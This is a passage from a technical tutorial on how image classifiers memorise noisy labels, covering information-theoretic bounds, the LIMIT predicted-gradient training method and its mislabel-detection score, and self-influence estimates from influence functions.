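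The last term in the same equation cannot be negative, so the weights must have stored at least the label entropy minus the training loss. If the mean training loss in this example falls to 1.0 nats (1.44 bits), the weights hold at least 1.8 bits of noise per image.

Adding the fourth term back to the loss would require estimating it, which Achille and Soatto point out is at least as hard as fitting the model. Their remedy is instead to penalise an upper bound on all the information that the weights hold about the data set, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$. When labels are completely random, storing one reduces the original loss by as much as it increases the information in the weights, so in theory memorising lowers the penalised loss only if $\beta$ is below 1. Three different convolutional networks, trained on 10,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, did switch abruptly from fitting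 the labels to ignoring them as $\beta$ approached 1. With real labels, a network could still learn over a wide range of $\beta$ above 1.

Achille and Soatto also measured how much more information a network stored as they randomised the labels of 30,000 images. Going from real to fully random labels added about 4.3 bits per image, somewhat more than the 3.32 bits in a random label. They could compute only the upper bound, so an overestimate is unsurprising.

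### A lower bound on training errors

Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that a network with little stored noise must get many noisy training labels wrong. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the prediction for image $i$ differs from its given label, and 0 otherwise. Let $H_{\text{total}}$ be the uncertainty about all the labels given the images, and $I_{\text{stored}}$ the stored label noise. For $n$ training examples and more than two classes,

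$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n e_i\Big] \ge \frac{H_{\text{total}} - I_{\text{stored}} - \sum_{i=1}^n H(e_i)}{\log_2 (K-1)}$$

The proof rests on Fano's inequality, a standard result that links uncertainty to the probability of error.

1. Suppose someone has an image and the trained network, and wants to find out the given label. They can first ask whether the network's prediction matches it, and the answer is worth $H(e_i)$ bits. If it does not match, $K-1$ labels remain, and singling one out takes at most $\log_2(K-1)$ bits. Together these must cover the whole remaining uncertainty, so $H(e_i) + P(e_i = 1)\log_2(K-1) \ge H(y_i \mid x_i, w)$.
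2. Add up this inequality over all the images. The uncertainty about all the labels together is never more than the sum of the separate uncertainties, so the right-hand sides add up to at least $H(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}, w)$.
3. By the definition of mutual information, this remaining uncertainty equals $H_{\text{total}} - I_{\text{stored}}$. Substituting this and solving for the sum of the error probabilities gives the bound.

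For a numerical answer, let $r$ be the expected training error rate and $s$ the stored noise in bits per image. In the MNIST case with 80% uniform noise, the bound becomes

$$H(r) + 3.17\,r \ge 3.26 - s$$

If $s = 0$, the two sides are equal at $r = 0.8$, and any smaller $r$ violates the inequality. For other values of $s$, one finds the smallest permitted $r$ numerically:

| Stored noise per image | Training errors, at least | Training accuracy, at most |
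|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 80% | 20% |
| 1 bit | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| 2 bits | 18.1% | 81.9% |
| 3 bits | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| 3.26 bits (everything) | 0% | 100% |

An 80% training error is the right outcome here, since a network that recognises every digit agrees with only 20% of these labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues' own training method, which limits how much label noise the weights store by predicting gradients without the labels, kept agreement at about 20% and did well on clean images.

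### A bound on the gap between training and test performance

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, bounded the expected difference between test loss and training loss:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\text{test loss} - \text{training loss}]\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\, I(w; S)}{n}}$$

$S$ is the whole training set, images and labels together. The information is measured in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The parameter $\sigma$ describes how widely the loss can vary. For a loss between $a$ and $b$, one can use $\sigma = (b-a)/2$, which is 1/2 for the error rate.

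If the weights did not depend on the training set, the training examples would be no different from new ones, and the expected gap would be zero. Xu and Raginsky proved that a dependence of $I$ units can shift the expected value of a quantity with spread $\tau$ by at most $\sqrt{2\tau^2 I}$. The average loss over $n$ independent examples has a spread of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and substituting this for $\tau$ gives the bound $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 I/n}$.

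The information in the weights has two parts, $I(w; S) = I(w; \mathbf{x}) + I(w; \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x})$. Describing the real pattern in the data takes a limited amount of information, however many examples there are. If the weights held 10,000 units of information, the bound on the gap in error rates would be 0.32 for 50,000 images and 0.03 for 5 million. Random errors have no pattern, so each one needs its own storage, and the stored noise grows in proportion to $n$. The $n$ under the square root then cancels. With one bit of noise per image, the bound never falls below 0.59. With all 3.26 bits, it stays above 1, which is useless because two error rates cannot differ by more than 1.

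*Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) generalises the bound by measuring information about a random subset of the training data, but no refinement of the bound can shrink the gap itself here, because the test labels in the theorem have the same noise as the training labels. A network that has memorised all its training labels has a training error of zero, but its error on new noisy labels is at least 0.8 because nobody can predict random mistakes. The gap is therefore at least 0.8 for any number of images.

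This also means the bound does not directly concern accuracy on clean images, which is usually what matters. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that limiting $I(w; \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x})$ is necessary for a useful bound, but only conjecture that it may also be sufficient for efficient learning algorithms.

### Limits of the measure

$I(w; \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x})$ is hard to use mainly because it is hard to compute. It depends on how the trained weights would vary across every set of labels that could have been drawn, and a single trained network provides only one sample of those weights.

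Weights can also hold information that the network never uses. Almost any two sets of labels lead to slightly different weights after a single step of gradient descent on the whole data set, so someone who knew the starting parameters could in principle reconstruct every label if the arithmetic were exact. Yet the network would have memorised nothing in the ordinary sense. A large $I(w; \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x})$ therefore does not prove memorisation, although a small one rules it out.

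The error bound is exact for uniform noise when the weights have stored none of it, but loose for other kinds of noise. Suppose that 40% of the images in every class carry the label of one similar class. The label entropy is 0.97 bits, and with no stored noise the bound guarantees a training error of only 13%, although the true minimum is 40%. The bound is loose here because its proof allows for nine possible wrong labels when there is only one. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) uses a version of Fano's inequality that counts only the labels an image of each class can receive. This version gives the correct 40% in the example, but it requires knowing the type of noise.

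Baygorrea and Gomes also avoid the problem of computing information in weights by measuring it in predictions. Among training images with the same true class, they calculate how much the network's prediction reveals about the given label. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST with uniform noise, ten times at each noise rate. The table shows the averages after 200 epochs, with their information values converted to bits per image:

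| Noise rate | Label noise in the data | Label noise in the predictions | Wrong labels fitted | Test accuracy at its peak | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.36 | 1.29 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 2.24 | 2.13 | 98.0% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 2.87 | 2.69 | 97.4% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 3.26 | 2.97 | 96.2% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

The predictions ended up containing more than 90% of the label noise at every noise rate. Test accuracy peaked after 3 to 6 epochs on average, but the predictions took 12 to 16 epochs to contain a tenth of the noise. As a check, Baygorrea and Gomes drew new noisy labels for the test images, and the predictions revealed almost nothing about those labels.

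However, the measure added little to simple counting. While the network was memorising, the measured share of the noise was only 3 to 4 percentage points above the minimum implied by the network's accuracy on correctly labelled and mislabelled images. Both approaches require the true labels, so they suit experiments with artificial noise rather than cleaning a real data set. Baygorrea and Gomes claim no formal relation between their measure and the information in weights. They tested only small fully connected networks, on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images.

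A network can also store information about wrong labels without predicting those labels. For example, it could use each stored wrong label to choose a different wrong label by a fixed rule. Its predictions would then match none of the stored labels but reveal all of them. Baygorrea and Gomes saw a milder version of this when they replaced every MNIST label with a wrong one. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below chance, because the network had learned which digit each image was not.

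Neither measure identifies the wrong labels. A detector needs a score for each training example, but $I(w; \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x})$ is a single number for a whole training procedure.

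## Comparing predicted gradients with cross-entropy gradients

Harutyunyan and colleagues used their analysis of stored label noise to develop a training method called LIMIT ("limiting label information memorization in training"). An auxiliary network predicts the classifier's gradients from the images alone, and the classifier learns only from these predictions. An image's label is probably wrong if its predicted gradient is far from its cross-entropy gradient, so the distance between the two serves as a score for each training example.

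### From information in weights to information in gradients

The stored label noise $I(w; \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x})$ is too hard to compute during training, so Harutyunyan and colleagues replaced it with something larger but more manageable. Gradient descent builds the final weights from the starting parameters and the gradients, so the weights cannot hold more information about the labels than all the gradients do together:

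$$I(w; \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(g_t; \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}, g_{<t})$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient that updates the classifier at step $t$, and $g_{<t}$ denotes all earlier gradients. Backpropagation uses the label only once, at the top of the network, so limiting the label information there limits it in every layer below.

Their first idea was to keep ordinary training and add this information to the loss as a penalty. The penalty has no effect when applied to the gradient with respect to the logits $a$. That gradient is $s(a) - y$, where $s$ is the softmax function. Someone who knows the images and the earlier gradients can already work out $s(a)$, so the only new information is the label, and the weights don't affect how much information it adds.

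One level further down, the gradient for the last layer is $(s(a) - y)z^T$, where $z$ holds the image's features. If an auxiliary network predicts the probabilities $s(r)$ for the image, the penalty becomes

$$\lambda\, \|z\|^2\, \|y - s(r)\|^2$$

The classifier can reduce the penalty only by shrinking its features, but larger weights in the last layer can make up for smaller features. The penalty therefore does little to stop memorisation.

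### The training loop

LIMIT goes further and discards the cross-entropy gradient when it updates the classifier. Each step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and compute the classifier's logits $a$ and the auxiliary network's logits $r$.
2. Compute the predicted gradient, $\mu = s(a) - s(r)$.
3. Backpropagate $\mu$ through the classifier and update the classifier's parameters.
4. Compute the cross-entropy gradient, $g = s(a) - y$. Update the auxiliary network to bring $\mu$ closer to $g$ and to keep $\mu$ short, treating the classifier's output as fixed.

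The Gaussian version of LIMIT measures the distance between $\mu$ and $g$ by squared error, and the Laplace version by absolute error. The names refer to the probability distributions for which these errors are the natural losses. In both versions, $s(a)$ cancels when one gradient is subtracted from the other, which leaves $\mu - g = y - s(r)$. Up to constant factors, the auxiliary network's losses are therefore

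$$\text{Gaussian: } \|y - s(r)\|^2 + \beta\,\|s(a) - s(r)\|^2$$

$$\text{Laplace: } 2\,(1 - s(r)_y) + \beta\,\|s(a) - s(r)\|^2$$

where $s(r)_y$ is the probability that the auxiliary network gives to the given label, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on long predicted gradients.

These formulas show that the auxiliary network is itself an image classifier. It does not take labels as input, but it is trained to predict the noisy labels. The main classifier learns to match the auxiliary network's predictions, because $s(a) - s(r)$ is the cross-entropy gradient with those predicted probabilities in place of the label. Any protection against wrong labels must therefore come from how the auxiliary network learns.

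In theory, a predicted gradient contains no new information about the labels, but only if the auxiliary network's parameters do not depend on them. In practice they do, and an auxiliary network that memorises wrong labels passes them on to the classifier. The penalty is meant to prevent this. Suppose that the classifier gives an image the probabilities 0.90 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.05 for ship, and that the label is "dog". With $\beta = 10$, the Gaussian loss for this image alone is lowest when the auxiliary network predicts $(y + \beta s(a))/(1 + \beta)$, which is 0.82 for cat, 0.14 for dog and 0.05 for ship. Without the penalty, the loss would be lowest when the auxiliary network predicts dog with probability 1.

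The penalty slows memorisation but does not rule it out. As the classifier follows the auxiliary network towards "dog", the auxiliary network can move further, and the penalty falls to zero once both predict "dog" with certainty. Slowing memorisation was enough within the 400 epochs of the MNIST experiments. Larger values of $\beta$ reduced overfitting and usually improved test accuracy, and Harutyunyan and colleagues call the penalty essential.

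They also give it a theoretical justification. If random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ is added to each of the $d$ components of $\mu$, and the average squared length of $\mu$ is at most $L^2$, then the new label information in one predicted gradient, in bits, is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d\, \log_2\big(1 + L^2/(d\sigma^2)\big)$$

With ten classes, $\sigma = 0.3$ and $L^2 = 0.1$, the bound allows 0.76 bits each time the network trains on an image. After five epochs the total exceeds the 3.26 bits in a label with 80% uniform noise, so the bound places no useful limit on a full training run. The later experiments also left out the random noise, because LIMIT trained faster and did about as well without it, and without noise the bound is infinite. The support for the penalty therefore comes mainly from experiments.

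The code is public in hrayrhar's repository *limit-label-memorization*, which has one version for reproducing the published experiments and a simpler, better commented version for other uses.

### What the auxiliary network learns from wrong labels

Squared error and absolute error treat wrong labels differently. Take a large group of similar cats, and let $q_k$ be the share of them labelled $k$. If the auxiliary network cannot tell these cats apart, it must give them all the same probabilities $s(r)$. Squared error is lowest when these probabilities equal the shares, $s(r) = q$. The average absolute error is $2(1 - \sum_k q_k\, s(r)_k)$, which is lowest when the most common label gets all the probability.

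*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) attributes the robustness of absolute error to its symmetry, meaning that the loss summed over all $K$ possible labels is the same for every prediction. Under uniform noise at rate $\epsilon$, the average loss is therefore the loss on clean labels multiplied by $1 - \epsilon K/(K-1)$, plus a constant. With ten classes and 40% noise, the factor is 0.56. The noise weakens the training signal but does not change which predictions are best, at least with unlimited data. Squared error equals absolute error plus the term $\|s(r)\|^2 - 1$, which does not depend on the label. This term favours spread-out predictions, which is why the Gaussian version's predictions end up matching the label shares.

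### The detection score

The score of an example is the distance between its predicted and cross-entropy gradients:

$$D = \|\mu - g\| = \|y - s(r)\|$$

Suppose the auxiliary network gives an image the probabilities 0.05 for cat, 0.90 for dog and 0.05 for ship. If the label is "cat", the difference between the two gradients is (0.95, −0.90, −0.05), with a length of 1.31. If the label is "dog", it is (−0.05, 0.10, −0.05), with a length of 0.12. The classifier's prediction does not affect this difference. If the classifier gave probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the predicted gradient would be (0.55, −0.60, 0.05) and the cross-entropy gradient for "cat" would be (−0.40, 0.30, 0.10), which are still 1.31 apart.

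The method compares gradients, but once the auxiliary network is trained, its predictions and the labels are enough to compute the score, without the classifier or further backpropagation. The score measures how badly the auxiliary network predicts the given label.

The score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes. When the given label has a probability of 0.05 in a ten-class set, the score is 1.34 if one other class has the remaining 0.95, but only 1.00 if the other nine classes share it equally. An example therefore ranks as more suspect when the model confidently predicts another class than when it is uncertain among many. This helps a little to separate mislabelled images from hard ones.

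The next table gives the scores for a large group of similar cats when the auxiliary network has learned the best predictions for the whole group and memorised nothing. The squared-error rows assume that the network predicts the label shares above, and the absolute-error rows assume that it predicts the most common label with certainty.

| Labels of the cats | Loss | Score of a cat labelled "cat" | Score of a mislabelled cat |
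|---|---|---|---|
| 40% uniform noise | squared error | 0.42 | 1.14 |
| 40% wrong, all "dog" | squared error | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 60% wrong, all "dog" | squared error | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 40% wrong, uniform or all "dog" | absolute error | 0 | 1.41 |
| 60% wrong, all "dog" | absolute error | 1.41 | 0 |

With 40% pair noise and squared error, the gap between the scores of correct and wrong labels is so small that a correctly labelled but unusual bird or truck can fall inside it. Absolute error leaves the widest possible gap, but a mistake about which label is most common reverses the scores completely. Such mistakes are more likely with pair noise than with uniform noise. In a group of ten similar cats, "dog" outnumbers "cat" 17% of the time with 40% pair noise, while some wrong label outnumbers "cat" less than 1% of the time with 40% uniform noise.

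### How well the score finds wrong labels

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested how well LIMIT detects wrong labels on data sets with artificial noise, using the version that had performed best on each. The AUC was above 99% on MNIST with 80% uniform noise and on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, and 91.1% on CIFAR-10 with 40% pair noise. They report no separate AUC for CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform noise, but show that the scores distinguish right from wrong labels well, with some overlap.

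Even with an AUC of 91.1%, a reviewer working down the ranked list would meet many false alarms before finding most of the errors. With 40% pair noise, about 6,400 of the 40,000 training labels are wrong, and on average roughly 3,000 correctly labelled images rank above each mislabelled one.

Without a comparison to the label, the length of the predicted gradient is not a useful score for finding mislabelled examples. The lengths for right and wrong labels were the same in the two easier cases and overlapped heavily in the harder ones. Harutyunyan and colleagues take this as a sign that the auxiliary network predicts the gradients that the correct labels would have produced, so the classifier can learn even from mislabelled images.

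For the original MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Clothing1M, the paper shows the highest-scoring images in each class, 8 per class for the first two datasets and 16 for Clothing1M. Many look mislabelled or ambiguous, which shows that the score can find natural errors. But nobody counted the errors among these images, so we can't tell how many of the flagged images are mislabelled. Every class also contributes the same number of images, even if it contains no errors.

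### Accuracy compared with other losses

LIMIT is also a way to train a usable classifier on noisy labels. The rival methods in the experiments were:

- absolute error as the classifier's own loss (MAE)
- forward correction, which estimates the noise transition matrix and corrects the loss with it
- DMI, a loss based on the determinant of the confusion matrix between predictions and given labels

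On MNIST, Harutyunyan and colleagues also tested the weak penalty described above and ordinary training with random noise added to the gradients at the logits. These are the average test accuracies over five runs with uniform noise, in per cent, for LIMIT without random noise:

| Method | 80% noise, 1,000 images | 80%, 10,000 | 80%, 48,000 | 89%, 48,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in gradients | 25.9 | 51.9 | 85.3 | 11.1 |
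| Laplace noise in gradients | 30.2 | 53.1 | 74.5 | 14.1 |
| Weak penalty | 28.8 | 67.0 | 89.3 | 12.7 |
| MAE | 25.1 | 74.6 | 93.2 | 17.6 |
| Forward correction | 19.0 | 61.2 | 89.1 | 12.3 |
| DMI | 30.3 | 79.0 | 88.8 | 12.5 |
| LIMIT, Gaussian | 37.1 | 82.0 | 94.7 | 16.0 |
| LIMIT, Laplace | 35.9 | 93.9 | 97.7 | 28.6 |

The weak penalty was about 2 points better than plain cross-entropy with 48,000 images and 3 points worse with 10,000. Adding random noise to the gradients mostly did harm. The noise hides the useful part of a gradient as much as the part that comes from a wrong label. It also averages out over many epochs, while the wrong label stays the same. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 shrinks to 0.015 when averaged over 400 epochs. Even with clean labels, adding noise lowered the score by at least 2 points with the full training set, whereas LIMIT did not lower it.

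The Laplace version did much better than the Gaussian one with 10,000 images or more, probably because absolute error is less sensitive to wrong labels. But using MAE directly as the classifier's loss did much worse than the Laplace version, so the penalty and the imitation step must also contribute.

On the harder data sets, Harutyunyan and colleagues added versions of LIMIT whose auxiliary network started from the best network trained with plain cross-entropy ("warm start"). Forward correction and DMI start from the same network, so these versions give the fairest comparison. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

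| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 40% uniform | 60% uniform | 80% uniform | 40% pair | CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 85.4 | 64.6 | 15.4 | 12.0 | 61.1 | 1.8 | 6.52 |
| Forward correction | 86.2 | 81.4 | 69.7 | 34.4 | 84.6 | 23.3 | 68.70 |
| DMI | 88.3 | 85.0 | 72.5 | 38.9 | 89.6 | 46.1 | 71.19 |
| LIMIT, Gaussian | 90.7 | 86.6 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 86.0 | 58.4 | 70.32 |
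| LIMIT, Laplace | 91.5 | 88.2 | 75.7 | 35.8 | 84.2 | 49.5 | 70.35 |
| LIMIT, Gaussian, warm start | 92.4 | 90.3 | 81.9 | 44.1 | 88.3 | 59.2 | 71.39 |
| LIMIT, Laplace, warm start | 92.2 | 90.2 | 82.9 | 44.3 | 90.0 | 60.8 | 70.53 |

With a warm start, LIMIT clearly beats its rivals on uniform noise, but its advantage shrinks as the noise becomes more realistic. At 60% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the better version is 10 points above DMI and 14 above plain cross-entropy. At 40% pair noise, the best version and DMI are about equal. On Clothing1M, the best version beats plain cross-entropy (68.91%) by 2.5 points, but its 0.2-point lead over DMI is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.4 points on each figure.

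Some of the competing methods might also have done better with different training settings. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained a smaller network with MAE on CIFAR-10 and reached 84.3% accuracy at 40% uniform noise and 47.9% at 80%, compared with 64.6% and 12.0% in the table. They used a different optimiser and learning-rate schedule, and MAE is evidently sensitive to such choices.

### When the method fails

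LIMIT depends on an auxiliary network that has not memorised the wrong labels. If it has, $s(r)$ is close to $y$ for every training image, so all the scores are near zero and the classifier learns the errors through the auxiliary network's predicted gradients. To guard against this, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ from 0 to 100 and kept the one with the best accuracy on the noisy validation set. This needs no verified labels, but it requires training the two networks several times.

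Consistent confusion is a more serious problem that no value of $\beta$ can fix. When most images of one kind carry the same wrong label, the auxiliary network learns that label as correct and flags the correctly labelled minority, as in the rows of the score table where 60% of the cats are labelled "dog". A noisy validation set contains the same confusion, so it cannot reveal the problem. Some classes can be confused in this way even when the overall noise rate is low. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) gives knitwear and sweaters in Clothing1M as an example of frequently confused labels, and they are a likely case. For such classes, a person should also check a sample of the unflagged images.

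Early in training, the auxiliary network predicts poor gradients, which on difficult data sets can spoil the classifier's starting parameters. The problem is worst for the Laplace version when there are many classes, because the gradient of absolute error at the logits is proportional to $s(r)_y\,(s(r) - y)$. With 100 classes, $s(r)_y$ starts at about 0.01, so learning starts about a hundred times slower than with cross-entropy. This is why MAE reached only 1.8% on CIFAR-100. On the same data set, a warm start raised the Laplace version from 49.5% to 60.8%, but the Gaussian version only from 58.4% to 59.2%.

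A warm start works because the starting network comes from the point of highest validation accuracy, before most of the memorising happens. A network that has already fitted its wrong labels would be a poor starting point for the auxiliary network, so LIMIT has to be part of training from early on. Someone who has only a finished classifier and its training data must train again, with two networks instead of one. In the CIFAR experiments the two networks were the same size, which roughly doubles the computation.

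### Later tests and newer results

Wang and Mao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, considered LIMIT for a different problem, in which a classifier learns from labelled images of one kind and must work on unlabelled images of another, such as rotated digits. They found the method rather complicated and hard to train in that setting. Their simpler replacement also has a second classifier that never uses the real labels. It learns from the main classifier's predicted labels, and a penalty keeps the two networks' parameters close together. Adding this to an existing method raised average accuracy on rotated digits from 86.4% to 89.6%. Wang and Mao did not deliberately corrupt the labels in these experiments, so the result gives little evidence about label noise. They also did not use the second classifier to look for wrong labels.

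Newer losses achieve similar or better accuracy with a single network. α-MAE, one of the losses that Lemire Paquin and colleagues propose, mixes absolute error with a loss that is linear in the logits, which removes the slow start. On CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform noise, a ResNet-34 trained with α-MAE reached 65.9%, compared with 60.8% for the best version of LIMIT. On CIFAR-10, they used a smaller network than Harutyunyan and colleagues did. α-MAE reached 88.2% at 40% noise, compared with 90.3% for LIMIT, and 62.1% at 80% noise, compared with 44.3%. They also report 81.3% on the "Worst" labels of CIFAR-10N and 59.4% on CIFAR-100N. LIMIT's original experiments do not include these human labels, which appeared later.

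On Clothing1M, other methods overtook LIMIT within the year. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) reports 73.8% without any clean training labels, using a network pretrained on ImageNet and a more balanced selection of the images. More recent methods do not always score higher. The two losses in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reached 69.97% and 69.89%, and *CARE* (2026), a method designed for data sets with rare classes, raised accuracy from 71.2% to 71.4%. When accuracies are this close, training details matter as much as the method. *Robust and On-the-fly Dataset Denoising for Image Classification* (2020) lists 72.5% for DMI on the validation images, 1.3 points more than Harutyunyan and colleagues measured on the test images.

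Verified labels make a larger difference. In the same comparison, a network trained only on the 50,000 clean labels of Clothing1M reached 75.2%, higher than any method that used only the million noisy labels, and combining the two sets gave about 80%. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) also uses clean labels to guide the correction of noisy ones, and reports 80.23%. Anyone with a budget for checking labels therefore has a strong reason to spend it, whichever training method they choose.

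Harutyunyan later developed another score for single examples, which measures the unique information an example contributes to training. It is based on how the network would differ if it were trained without that example.

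## Self-influence: estimating what removing an example would do

A network can usually predict an image's correct label without training on that image, because similar images carry the same label. A randomly wrong label doesn't match the labels of similar images, so the network can learn it only from the mislabelled image. Removing an image and retraining should therefore raise the loss on its own label far more when that label is wrong. Self-influence estimates this rise.

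Measuring the rise directly takes one training run per example. At an hour per run, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take nearly six years of computing. Two runs on identical data also end with different losses, which can hide the small effect of a single image, so each run would need several repeats. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates the rise without retraining. It uses the influence function, a formula from robust statistics that needs only the trained network.

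### Deriving the formula

Let $R(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(z_i, w)$ be the training loss, where $z_i$ is an image with its label, and let $\hat w$ be the parameters that minimise it. We give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and calculate how far $\hat w$ moves.

1. At the new minimum $\hat w + \Delta$, the gradient of $R(w) + \epsilon\,\ell(z, w)$ is zero.
2. For a small $\epsilon$, this gradient is roughly $\nabla R(\hat w) + H\Delta + \epsilon g$. Here $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss and $g$ is the gradient of the example's own loss, both at $\hat w$. The first term is zero because $\hat w$ is a minimum.
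3. Solving for the change in the parameters gives $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} g$.
4. The example already has weight $1/n$ in the training loss, so removing it means $\epsilon = -1/n$ and $\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g$.
5. The example's own loss then changes by about $g^T \Delta$:

$$\text{rise in own loss} \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g^T H^{-1} g$$

The factor $1/n$ is the same for every example, so we can rank examples by $g^T H^{-1} g$ alone. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to an example, which reverses the sign, so a list sorted by their version must start with the most negative values. If the $g$ on the left is replaced with the gradient of a different example, the formula estimates the effect on that example's loss, which is useful when a trusted set is available.

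The inverse Hessian accounts for all the other examples. Removing an example has little effect in directions where the curvature is strong, because changing the parameters there would raise the loss on many other examples. The effect can be large where the curvature is weak, since the removed example may have determined the parameters almost alone.

### A worked case with five numbers

Suppose the model is a single number $m$, the data are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, and the loss is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(x - m)^2$. The best $m$ is the mean, 4. Removing the 12 lowers the mean to 2 and raises the loss on the 12 from 32 to 50. Removing one of the 2s raises the mean to 4.5 and the loss on that 2 from 2 to 3.125. In the formula, $g = m - x$, $H = 1$ and $n = 5$.

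| Value | Gradient | Exact rise in own loss | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −8 | 18 | 12.8 |
| each 2 | 2 | 1.125 | 0.8 |

The ranking is right, but both estimates are 29% too low. Removing the 12 moves the mean by 2, but the formula gives 1.6 because it divides by 5 instead of 4. The formula also treats the loss as a straight line, although the loss curves upwards. With 50,000 values, the error would shrink to about 0.003%.

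Even the exact score depends on the errors differing from each other. Adding a second 12 lowers the exact score of each 12 from 18 to 9.8 and raises that of each 2 from 1.1 to 2.4. With three 12s and two 2s, each 2 scores 10.1 and each 12 scores 4.5. Self-influence therefore has the same weakness to consistent confusion as the LIMIT score.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that $\hat w$ is at a minimum of $R$, but deep networks rarely reach one, particularly if training stops early. When they don't, $\nabla R(\hat w)$ is not zero, and the formula leaves out part of the true change in the parameters.

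The Hessian must also be invertible, with positive curvature in every direction. This fails even for an ordinary softmax layer. Adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero. Deep networks have many nearly flat directions, and away from a minimum the curvature can be negative in some of them.

Finally, the change must be small, and a large data set does not guarantee this. In linear regression, an example's leverage $h$ is how far its own prediction moves when its label moves by one unit. With half squared error and a residual $r$ (the gap between label and prediction), the formula gives $r^2 h$, but the exact rise in loss is $\frac{1}{2} r^2 \left(1/(1-h)^2 - 1\right)$. For an example with $r = 2$ and $h = 0.3$, the estimate is 1.2 and the exact rise is 2.1. For one with $r = 1$ and $h = 0.9$, the estimate is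 only 0.9 but the exact rise is 49.5, so the formula ranks the second example below the first when it should be above. The formula ranked the five numbers correctly because they all had the same leverage, 0.2. A large network can memorise an image so well that the leverage is near 1 and the residual near 0. Self-influence then shrinks, and a later section returns to this problem.

Koh and Liang compared the formula's predictions with actual retraining. For logistic regression on MNIST, the predicted and actual changes in the loss of a test image matched closely for the 500 most influential training images. For a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged and had some negative curvature, the correlation over the 100 most influential images was still 0.86. However, they retrained this network from its existing parameters rather than from a new random start. This keeps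 the result close to the original network, which favours a formula that assumes small changes.

### Approximating the inverse Hessian

A network with 11 million parameters has a Hessian with 121 trillion entries, which would take about 480 terabytes to store. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without storing it, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, and iterative methods use these products to approximate $H^{-1}g$. One such approximation is enough to estimate the influence of every training example on one test image, but self-influence needs a separate approximation for each training example. Koh and Liang used up to 10 repeats of 5,000 steps for one test image. Doing the same for 50,000 training images would take up to 2.5 billion products, compared with 5 million single-image gradients in 100 epochs of training.

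The approximations differ mainly in how they treat directions of low curvature. Suppose the Hessian has only two directions. The common direction corresponds to features that all the images share and has a curvature of 1. The rare direction corresponds to a feature found in 1% of the images and has a curvature of 0.01. A typical image with a wrong label has a gradient of length 1 in the common direction, and an unusual image with a correct label has a gradient of length 0.2 in the rare direction.

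| Method | Typical image, wrong label | Unusual image, correct label |
|---|---|---|
| exact inverse | 1 | 4 |
| damping with $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| LiSSA, stopped after 50 steps | 1 | 1.6 |
| strongest direction only | 1 | 0 |
| no Hessian | 1 | 0.04 |

The exact inverse ranks the unusual image first. This is correct as an estimate of influence, because few other images would help the network classify it, but it is a mistake when the goal is to find wrong labels. Every approximation in the table lowers the unusual image's score, so a less accurate estimate of influence can be more useful for detecting wrong labels.

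Damping adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. If the Hessian has directions $v_j$ with curvatures $\kappa_j$, the score becomes

$$\sum_j \frac{(g^T v_j)^2}{\kappa_j + \lambda}$$

A large enough $\lambda$ makes every denominator positive, but as $\lambda$ grows, the score approaches $\|g\|^2/\lambda$ and loses its information about curvature. Many methods also replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which treats the logits as a linear function of the parameters. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, $G$ never has negative curvature, so $G + \lambda I$ is invertible for any positive $\lambda$.

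LiSSA, a stochastic method that Koh and Liang adopted, starts with $r_0 = g$ and repeats

$$r_j = g + \big(I - \alpha(G + \lambda I)\big)\, r_{j-1}$$

Each step estimates $G$ from a new small batch, which adds noise. After enough steps, $\alpha r_j$ is close to $(G + \lambda I)^{-1} g$. In a direction of damped curvature $\kappa$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \alpha\kappa$. If $\alpha\kappa$ is 0.001, 37% of the initial error remains after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. The flat directions, where influence can be largest, therefore converge last.

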